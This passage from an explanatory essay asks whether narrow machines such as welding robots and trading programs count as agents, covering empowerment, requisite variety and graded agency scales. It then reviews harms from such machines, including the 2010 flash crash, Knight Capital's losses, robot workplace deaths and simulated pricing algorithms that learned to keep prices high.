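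Dias Ferreira also allows for refraining, in which an agent may evaluate a situation and select waiting or doing nothing from the same list as its other options. The replay robot doesn't refrain between shifts, because it is merely idle. Refraining in this sense is a much weaker power than Steward's, since it doesn't require two outcomes to be possible in exactly the same circumstances, but an engineer could check whether a machine has it.

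### Whether Jones could have done otherwise

The best-known argument against requiring alternatives comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility". In the paper's example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it, say by manipulating his brain, if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible for what he did.

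Frankfurt used his cases to attack the principle that a person is morally responsible only if he could have done otherwise. He took it for granted that Jones was an agent, so applying the argument to agency takes a further step. Jones plainly acts when he carries out his decision, so if he had no alternative, acting doesn't require one.

A defender of two-way powers can answer that Jones had an alternative. If Black had stepped in, Jones's body would have made the same movements, but Black would have caused them. So Jones could have refrained from making the movements himself, even though he couldn't have prevented them. In the debate about responsibility, critics call this alternative a "flicker of freedom", too slight to affect whether we should blame him. The answer works better for agency, because the question there is only whether the movement was Jones's own doing, and it would not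 have been if Black had stepped in.

Even if Frankfurt's argument carries over, it does little to support the claim that the replay robot is an agent. It would show that something can act without having alternatives, but not that everything without alternatives acts. Jones weighs his reasons and acts on them, while the replay robot has no reasons to weigh.

### A robot that sets cylinders upright

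In their book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use a simple example to reject the demand that an agent set its own goals. A small robot moves about on a table among some cylinders. When it detects that one has fallen, it goes to the cylinder and sets it upright. List and Pettit count a system as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act on the first to satisfy the second. The robot meets these conditions, although its designer gave it its only goal.

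The picking robot meets List and Pettit's conditions, since its picture represents the parts in the bin, its program favours getting one out, and the arm acts accordingly. The quoting program does too, since it represents the market and its own holdings and acts to bring those holdings back towards zero. But the replay robot has no state that represents whether a panel is there, and the order-slicing program has none that represents whether anyone bought the last 2,000 shares. Neither meets the conditions when the goal is a finished weld or a filled order. One can therefore deny that these two machines are agents without asking where their goals came from.

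List and Pettit's supporters can add that humans don't choose their first goals either. Hunger and the fear of falling come from evolution, and people get their language and many of their ambitions from their parents. If the cylinder robot is not an agent because its goals came from elsewhere, then it seems that no human is an agent either.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to invent its goals, so this objection, though good against that requirement, doesn't apply to their view. They accept that some norms, such as social ones, partly originate outside the individual. But the individual must take them on, succeed or fail by them, and be affected by the result. Evolution may have produced thirst, but it is the person who dies if she finds no water. The cylinder robot, by contrast, is no worse off if every cylinder stays lying on its side.

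People also pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and some go on hunger strike. Barandiaran and his co-authors allow for this by extending self-maintenance beyond the body. A habit can also sustain itself, since each repetition makes the next more likely, and a person may act to preserve her habits or way of life. They think robots could in principle develop self-sustaining patterns of behaviour without having a metabolism. The extension makes the definition more believable for people, but it becomes less clear whether the definition excludes machines. A picking robot that learned from its own grasps might well acquire habits, and anyone applying the definition would then have to decide whether the robot acted to preserve them or merely had them.

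### Whose failure a bad weld is

Suppose a technician teaches the replay robot the wrong path, so that every weld lands five millimetres from the seam. The robot repeats the path perfectly, and the welds are failures only because the factory wanted them somewhere else. If the designers moved the seam to match, the unchanged robot would succeed with the same movements. But a bacterium that swims into poison has failed regardless of what anyone wants from it. On the strict view, this difference exists because the bacterium has a stake in the outcome, which looser definitions of an agent do not require.

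The strict view also explains why some of a person's own movements aren't actions. When a woman with Parkinson's disease waves to a friend, she could have kept her hand still, and the wave can fail by her own standard if the friend doesn't see it. Neither is true when the disease makes her hand shake a minute later. A definition based on unsupervised action treats the two movements alike, because both come from her body and nobody approved either of them.

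## What a small set of actions does to agency

The commenter who called welding robots agents in 2012 also thought they were stupid, partly because such a robot has "hardly any degrees of freedom". Whether that makes it less of an agent depends on the definition. If an agent only has to act without a person's approval, a machine with one possible action can qualify. A definition that requires choosing actions by their predicted consequences excludes that machine, because a choice needs at least two options. Under this second definition, it is also unclear whether a machine with eight options is less of an agent than a person with thousands.

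### Three counts of a machine's freedom

People use "degrees of freedom" for three different counts. Engineers use it for the number of independent ways a machine's body can move, which is six for a typical welding arm. It can also mean the number of actions the machine's hardware and permissions would allow if it ran a different program, or the number of actions its current program ever selects.

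The replay robot scores six, many and one. If we distinguish just ten angles for each of its six joints, the arm can take 10^6 (a million) poses.

| Machine | Joints | Actions open to it | Actions its program selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay robot | Six | A million poses or more | One next pose at each step |
| Picking robot | Six | A million poses or more | One of eight grasps, depending on the picture |
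| Order-slicing program | None | Any order within the firm's limits | 2,000 shares, every minute |
| Quoting program | None | Any permitted pair of prices | One pair for each state of the market and its holdings |

A seventh joint would let the welding arm reach around obstacles and take many more poses, but the arm would still repeat one path. A better program could let it follow more paths without any change to its body.

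### Whether two options are enough

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay on how to model agents mathematically, treats the number of available actions as a difference of degree, with a thermostat having few and a human having more. The essay's smallest agent is "twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and can only twitch or not twitch. Its utility function ranks twitching above not twitching, so it always twitches. It is as repetitive as the replay robot, but the essay counts it as an agent because it maximises a utility function, whereas nothing in the replay robot ranks one path above another.

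The essay stipulates that twitch-bot is an agent, so a human case is more persuasive to a sceptic. Suppose a paralysed woman can communicate only by blinking or not blinking when asked a question. She has two options at any moment, but she can still dictate a letter or refuse an operation, and nobody would conclude that she had stopped being an agent. With twenty yes-or-no answers, she can pick out one of about a million (2^20) messages.

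The woman seems to have many options after all, because she can blink in long sequences that have different results. So the number of actions available at one moment is a poor measure of a system's options. A better measure would count the different results the system can bring about over time.

### Measuring options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. The idea comes from the theory of communication. One treats the system's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end, then calculates how much information could get through:

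```
empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S′)
I(A; S′)    = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)
```

A is the action and S′ is the later sensor state. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which action the system took. The difference is the information the action carries about the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible actions.

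The calculation is easy if each action always has the same result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty, and the best distribution makes every result equally likely. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the sensors can tell apart:

```
one action:                     log2 1 = 0 bits
two distinguishable actions:    log2 2 = 1 bit
eight distinguishable grasps:   log2 8 = 3 bits
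```

The picking robot gets 3 bits only if its camera shows a different scene after each of its eight grasps. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality (2024)* gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Pushing the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. If the picking robot could sense only whether its gripper was holding something, its sensor would have two possible readings, and the eight grasps could give it at most 1 bit. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. If one grasp in ten slips and leaves the bin as it was, the 3 bits fall to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

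Empowerment also depends on where a system is. The earliest illustration was a maze in which an agent has the same five actions everywhere: move north, east, south or west, or stay put. Five steps allow 5^5 = 3,125 sequences, but many end on the same square. From the middle of a large open grid, they lead to 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.9 bits. From a corner they lead to 21 squares (4.4 bits), and from the end of a long corridor to only six (2.6 bits).

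A trading program's empowerment can depend heavily on what counts as a result. Suppose a simple program can buy one share, sell one share or do nothing in each of ten rounds, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences. If each sequence leaves a different sensor reading, such as a full record of the trades, the program's empowerment is about 15.8 bits. But if only its net position matters, there are 21 possible results, from ten shares sold to ten shares bought, and its empowerment is 4.4 bits.

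To reach 4.4 bits, the program would have to make all 21 positions equally likely. Picking trades at random wouldn't do this, because only one sequence ends with ten shares bought, while 8,953 end where they started. Most random runs would finish near zero, and the program's actions would carry only about 3.4 bits.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups (2026)* makes the choice of results explicit with a "sensor" in its formula that selects which parts of the future state count. Which parts should count depends on the purpose. A risk manager may need only the net position, but an exchange has reason to look at the whole sequence of trades. The Norwegian day traders who exploited Timber Hill's program, for example, made their money from the order in which they placed their trades.

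### When there is only one action

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses empowerment to set a minimum for agency. A system must have at least two feasible ways of acting that lead to measurably different futures outside it. Tsiokos simulated a system that changes over time but has only one available action, and its empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps.

This result follows from the definition, because a choice with only one option can't carry information. Tsiokos presents it as a check on the method, and it gives no independent reason to deny that a single-action machine is an agent. But anyone who accepts the definition should put the boundary between one action and two, and nothing in the definition supports a boundary between few actions and many.

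In another check, an external schedule determined what happened next in the simulation, and the system's own actions had no effect. A model that wrongly treated the schedule as the system's action gave an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gave 0. The order-slicing program closely resembles this system, because the clock determines when it sends and a trader has already decided how much. Recording "send" or "don't send" at every moment, as though the program might have done either, would make the same mistake.

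Tsiokos also found that influence can grow without any new actions. In a small simulated world, a system moved left or right around a ring. In one version, the effect of a move depended on its timing, so moving left then right could lead somewhere different from moving right then left. With a single move, both versions had a median empowerment, a measure of influence, of 1.05 bits. With two moves, the version in which timing mattered had 1.66 bits and the other had 1.12.

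The replay robot is harder to score, because empowerment assumes the controller can choose any available action. The million poses give about 20 bits if everything the motors can do counts as available, but the score is 0 if only the taught path counts. The 20 bits measure what a technician or a better program could do with the arm.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, distinguish empowerment from the information that a system's actual behaviour carries. Empowerment is an upper limit, and the actual information may be far below it. The picking robot always takes the same grasp for a given picture, so its behaviour then carries 0 bits, although the maximum for eight grasps is 3 bits. Steward, who requires real alternatives, would count only the 0 bits.

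### How few responses limit control

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, described a different effect of having few options in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His *law of requisite variety* applies to a regulator, meaning anything that responds to disturbances to keep some result steady. The fewer responses a regulator has, the more the result varies with the disturbances.

Suppose car panels arrive in 12 positions, from 0 to 11 millimetres too far left. A welding robot has a camera and three stored paths, which are shifted left by 0, 4 and 8 millimetres. For each panel, it uses the path that comes closest without overshooting. A panel that is 7 millimetres out gets the 4-millimetre path, so the weld misses the seam by 3 millimetres. The error is always 0, 1, 2 or 3 millimetres.

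No other choice of three paths could leave fewer than four different errors. With any one path, 12 different panel positions produce 12 different errors, so each path can produce a particular error for only one position. Three paths can therefore produce that error for at most three positions:

```
different results ≥ disturbances ÷ responses = 12 ÷ 3 = 4
```

The replay robot has one path, so all 12 errors remain. A robot with 12 paths could remove the variation completely, but it would also need the camera to match a path to each panel. The law gives the best result possible with a given number of responses, and a badly informed machine will do worse.

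The argument assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results, but this is often false in practice. If any weld within 3 millimetres of the seam is sound, the four remaining errors all lead to the same result, a good weld, so three paths are enough. Acting repeatedly can also add responses. A thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, but if it can switch once a minute, there are 1,024 possible patterns in ten minutes. These patterns let it cope with open windows, cold nights and a room full of guests.

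Ashby's law is therefore a reason to think that a machine with few responses is less capable, but not that it is less of an agent. A human welder limited to the same three paths would still be an agent, even though she would leave the same errors.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Some recent writers grade systems on several scales instead of looking for a single boundary. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) report that "agent" still has no standard definition in AI research. They survey ways of measuring "agenticness" on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. The number of options a system has is not one of these dimensions.

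Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, place agents along seven dimensions: the capacities to represent the world, pursue goals, form expectations, make decisions, plan, learn, and do all this without outside control. Systems that respond to a stimulus with one of a fixed set of responses, such as a nerve cell or a motion-detecting light switch, have only the most basic kind of agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust also ranks low on these dimensions, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is some sort of agent.

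The light switch ranks low more because its responses are fixed than because they are few. A panel of forty such switches would have many more responses but still couldn't learn, plan or form an expectation.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal test that Kenton and his colleagues proposed. The paper requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. Each requirement has three levels.

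| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | Reacts to the latest reading | Uses a running estimate of the situation | Draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs |
| Predicting outcomes | Knows what tends to go with what | Predicts the effect of an action | Imagines what would have happened otherwise |
| Adapting | Adjusts to the context | Updates the numbers in its policy | Reflects on its approach and changes it |

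They rate a robotic gripper that learns from failed grasps at the middle level on all three scales. They rate a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, at the middle level for generating actions but at the lowest level on the other two scales. The gripper therefore ranks higher, although a language model can produce far more outputs. These ratings may be unfair to language models, especially recent ones, but they show how little this account depends on the number of options.

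Miehling and colleagues describe agency as a spectrum with a lower limit. Their definition, like the causal test, excludes the thermostat. A picking robot that keeps learning from its mistakes would match the gripper in their table, but a robot with the same arm and eight grasps and a fixed program would fall below the limit.

### Profiles of the four machines

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They count the range of actions available to a system towards its efficacy, which is its power to affect its environment. They note that philosophers sometimes connect this range with autonomy, but they define autonomy as acting without external direction or control.

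A system has "constrained" impact if it can take few actions or if its actions have little effect. The efficacy score combines impact with the kind of environment the system acts in. In a "mediated" environment, a system affects the world only through people.

A system that only observes scores E.0 in every environment. A system with a constrained impact scores E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. An intermediate impact raises each of these three scores by one point and a comprehensive impact raises them by two, so the highest possible score is E.5.

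Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car, among other systems. They do not rate factory robots or trading programs, so the first four rows below are estimates based on their descriptions and examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay robot | A.1 | E.3 | GC.0 or GC.1 | G.1 |
| Order-slicing program | A.1 | E.2 or E.3 | GC.0 or GC.1 | G.1 |
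| Picking robot | A.3 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Quoting program | A.3 | E.2 or E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

An autonomy score of A.1 is for a system that carries out a single automated task. All four machines fit that description, but so does AlphaGo, which gets A.3 because it evaluates and executes its moves without supervision, while people start the games and deal with technical problems. By the same reasoning, the picking robot and the quoting program deserve A.3. The other two machines stay at A.1 because they don't evaluate anything.

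The trading programs have two possible efficacy scores because a financial market doesn't fit any of the three environments. It isn't simulated, it isn't mediated in the required sense because an order can take effect without anyone interpreting it, and it isn't physical because that category is for systems that handle tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel clearly think it matters whether a program trades directly, because they contrast one that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.

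The replay robot might not qualify as an agent at all, depending on its score for goal complexity. A system that pursues no goal scores GC.0 and isn't an agent under this scale. The robot scores GC.1, for pursuing a single goal directly, if its goal is to reach the taught poses, but GC.0 if the only goal that counts is a sound weld. The quoting program scores higher because it has to balance profit against the risk of a large holding over a long series of trades.

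All four machines score G.1 for generality, since each has one task. The commenter's other remark, that a trading program can't decide to become an entrepreneur, is also about generality. Being unable to start a business limits the range of things the program can do, but it doesn't make the program any less active within its market, just as AlphaGo's inability to play chess doesn't make its Go moves any less its own.

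The table also separates a system's options from its effects. AlphaGo can choose among as many as 361 points on the board, yet it scores E.1 because everything it does stays inside a game. The replay robot has only one possible next pose, but it scores E.3 because it moves heavy machinery in a factory. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring a system's control over its environment by its empowerment, scored from 0 to 1. On that measure, a robot bound to its taught path would get 0, the same score as a system that only observes, even though the robot welds cars.

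The conflict arises because empowerment measures how much difference it makes *which* action a system takes. A system with one action can change the world a great deal and still score 0. There is also no obvious way to convert bits into a score between 0 and 1. Dividing a system's empowerment by the maximum possible for its number of actions is one option, but the score then no longer reflects the size of the action set. A device with two reliable actions gets 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and a robot with eight reliable grasps gets 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

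### Influence without an aim

A critic can object that empowerment measures influence but ignores what the influence is for. A robot that chooses one of eight distinguishable grasps by rolling a die has the same 3 bits of empowerment as the picking robot, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. A system can also have a clear goal and very little influence. Tsiokos accepts both points and writes, "Empowerment is not a goal theory."

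Salge and colleagues deliberately left goals out because they wanted to measure how prepared an agent is for whatever may come. Being prepared is also why most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues recognise that a machine built to maximise its empowerment won't work towards the result its owner wants if that result leaves it with few options. The order-slicing program would do its job poorly if it were built this way, because completing the order leaves it with nothing to do.

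A system's influence may even be irrelevant to every goal it could have. Suppose an engineer fits the picking robot with a lamp that can show 1,024 colours, all visible to the robot's camera. If the robot can choose a colour along with each grasp, its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 13, but the lamp doesn't help it pick parts from the bin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap between empowerment and goal-relevant influence can be arbitrarily large.

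The natural reply is to combine empowerment with an account of goals, and their paper shows one way to do it. They are concerned with a robot that assists a person, and they ask how much the person's goal shows in what happens. One can apply the same mathematics to a machine. Suppose that a factory tells the picking robot which of eight kinds of part to fetch, and that an observer doesn't know the instruction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the information that the observer gains about the goal by watching *goal revelation*, and prove that it can never exceed empowerment:

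```
goal revelation ≤ information carried by actual behaviour ≤ empowerment
```

If each instruction leads to a different grasp, the observer gains log2 8 = 3 bits, enough to identify the part. The lamp adds nothing unless its colour depends on the instruction, and even then the total can't exceed 3 bits. The robot that rolls a die has an empowerment of 3 bits but a goal revelation of 0, because its grasps don't depend on any goal.

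Goal revelation still doesn't show that a system can achieve its goal. Suppose someone mixes up the labels in the robot's program, so that it fetches a bolt when the factory asks for a bracket, a bracket when the factory asks for a washer, and so on. An observer who knows about the mix-up can still work out every instruction, so goal revelation stays at 3 bits, but the robot never fetches the right part. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a further measure, which Heitzig and a co-author, Potham, had developed earlier:

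```
power = log2 of the sum, over all goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ
```

In the original version, the exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more than a gamble. If the robot is certain to fetch whichever of the eight parts the factory asks for, the sum is 8 and the robot's power is 3 bits. If ζ = 2 and the robot has an even chance of success for each part, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and its power is 1 bit. If the labels are mixed up, the sum is zero and the robot's power is minus infinity. The lamp makes no difference in any of these cases.

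Empowerment is a poor substitute for the other two measures even in ordinary conditions. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

None of these measures can show that a machine has a goal, because they begin with a list of possible goals. But they do clarify what a small action set prevents. If the replay robot can only follow its taught path, its movements are the same whatever goal anyone attributes to it, so they aren't evidence for one goal over another. A thermostat has two actions, but someone who watched the heater and a thermometer for an evening could work out the temperature the owner had chosen.

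## What harm narrow machines have done by acting on their own

Factory robots and trading programs have done serious damage despite having few options. The machines in the best-known accidents were agents in the 2012 commenter's sense, because they acted without a person approving each step. But the lack of approval may not have caused the harm. A machine can also cause damage because it is fast or strong, acts on a large scale, or is good at pursuing its goal. One way to separate these causes is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without one of them.

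### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value before the index regained much of the loss. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares.

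Their account begins with an investment firm that decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm gave the job to an execution algorithm similar to the order-slicing program, but paced by trading volume instead of the clock. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did.

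The times below are for New York.

- **2:32 p.m.** The program starts selling. The first buyers include high-frequency traders, whose own programs hold contracts only briefly.
- **2:41 p.m.** The high-frequency traders start to sell what they have bought. The price falls by about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 p.m.** In the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth. Together they end up with only about 200 more than before.
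- **2:45:28 p.m.** The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds. When it resumes, the price steadies and then rises.
- **2:51 p.m.** The program finishes.

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the trading was the same contracts moving between fast traders, and the program's own sales had helped to set it off. As the volume rose, the program sold faster into a market that was running out of buyers.

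The same firm had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The earlier sale also used programs that acted without approval, so the lack of approval can't be the whole explanation. The rule used by the 6 May program let it sell too much too quickly.

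Unlike the order-slicing program, the 2010 program passes Franklin and Graesser's test of agency, because its orders affected the trading volume it sensed. This feedback made it more dangerous, because volume was a poor guide to whether the market could absorb its orders.

Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, said that just before the pause the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually one tick (the smallest price step), reached 26 ticks for less than a millisecond. No person could have stepped in that quickly, and the safeguard that halted the fall was a machine that acted without human approval.

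The CFTC and SEC staffs also described a second crisis, in individual shares, caused by trading programs that stopped. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved sharply, and so many did so at once that few serious offers were left. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post when they must quote something but don't want to trade. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent or less, and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled such trades.

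The selling program's share of the blame is disputed. CME objected that the firm's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. Probably no single program explains the crash. The selling program started in an unsettled market full of other fast programs, and a calmer market might well have absorbed its orders.

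### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 are easier to trace to one faulty system. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

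In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new kind of order correctly. On the eighth server, the same setting switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders over and over because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this to the router.

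Knight's faulty code processed 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. Other investors also got better or worse prices than they would have without the error. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

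Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

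The SEC found gaps at almost every point where someone or something could have stopped the orders.

| Possible safeguard | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check new code | No such requirement for the router |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | None |
| An automatic stop at a financial limit | A $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected, but no link from the limit to the router |
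| An alarm for staff | A monitoring screen that sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| Instructions for disconnecting a faulty system | None |

Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't broadly review its protection against mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

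Power Peg wasn't pursuing any goal skilfully when it did its damage. Its counter had given it feedback about its goal, so it had passed the test drawn from the 1943 cybernetics paper, but without the counter it failed. A clerk who made the same mistake and sent one needless order a minute would have sent 45 before anyone fixed the problem.

Requiring a trader to approve every child order would have prevented the loss but made a high-speed router pointless. An automatic limit would have interfered much less with Knight's trading. The SEC also stressed controls, warning that without them speed can turn an "otherwise manageable error" into an extreme event.

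### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Robot arms can kill workers. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths involving robots over those 26 years. Layne, who worked at NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on safety at work, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved.

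Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In at least 32 cases, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, including 12 while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Four deaths involved welding robots.

Layne also recounts the first known robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. In a 1984 case, a worker entered a robot's enclosure without switching off the power, and the arm struck him, as the replay robot would have done.

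If a technician taught the robot its path, a person had already approved the movement, so lack of approval explains little here. Nobody checked that the path was clear when the arm moved, and the arm was strong enough to crush a person. A gate that cuts the power when someone opens it would prevent many such deaths without changing how the robot selects its movements. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarded enclosures, complete shutdown and a lock on the power supply during maintenance.

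The number of deaths is uncertain. Layne thinks his search may have missed some cases, partly because "robot" has no clear definition. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH researchers had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than Layne found over a longer period. A broader definition of "robot" might explain some of the difference.

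The number of deaths Layne counted stayed fairly steady, with seven in the first six years and seven to nine in each five-year period after that. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. US installations may not have grown at the same rate, but the deaths clearly didn't multiply as robots spread.

Injuries are much more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. About 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work, and only one led to death benefits. The yearly number fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped, though their study doesn't test this.

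Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot acting on its own. The robot had power in 522 claims and no power in 202, and the reviewers couldn't tell in the rest. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, including injuries from lifting parts or loading a machine. Counts of "robot-related" injuries therefore overstate the harm robots do by themselves, even if they miss some accidents.

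Two other studies describe more serious accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* covers 77 accidents from severe injury reports sent to the US safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots. It recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, because finger amputations were a particular problem. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Over 95% of these accidents were in manufacturing.

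### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Power Peg did harm because it was broken, but a program can also harm people by doing what its owner wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed this by simulating two competing firms whose pricing programs learned by trial and error.

In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices. Each program could see the two prices from the previous round, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers, which estimated the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After every round it updated one number. With the settings from the economists' main example, the rule was

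```
new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate
             + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for next situation)
```

This method is called Q-learning. Suppose a program's estimate for some price is 6.20. It charges that price, earns 0.337 and reaches a situation where the best estimate is 6.00. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.337 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.18, so the program now rates that price slightly lower. At first the programs chose mostly at random, so that they would try everything. Over time they chose the price with the highest estimate more often.

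The economists compared the results with two calculated benchmarks. If making the product costs 1, ordinary competition would lead both firms to charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each per round. If they acted together as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. In the main example, the programs ended up 85% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit:

```
(0.320 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85
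```

Across most other learning settings, the figure was between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the economists made one program undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and over several more rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The first program usually lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting. The programs couldn't communicate, and their designers had given them only the goal of profit, with no instructions to cooperate or to punish price cuts.

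The harm here would fall on customers, and it comes from the program's skill in pursuing a goal. That skill is narrow, and the program is far simpler than most commercial software, with only 15 prices to choose from and a few thousand stored numbers. Human managers who agreed to set prices this way would normally be breaking competition law, but it is less clear how the law should treat programs that reach the same result without an agreement.

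### How far the simulations apply to real markets

The usual criticism is that the programs learn far too slowly. In the main example, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. After 100,000 rounds, the programs were still picking about two-thirds of their prices at random, which no real firm would accept.

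The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Both firms have the same costs and use the same learning method, and demand never changes. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and concluded in *Artificial Collusion* that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

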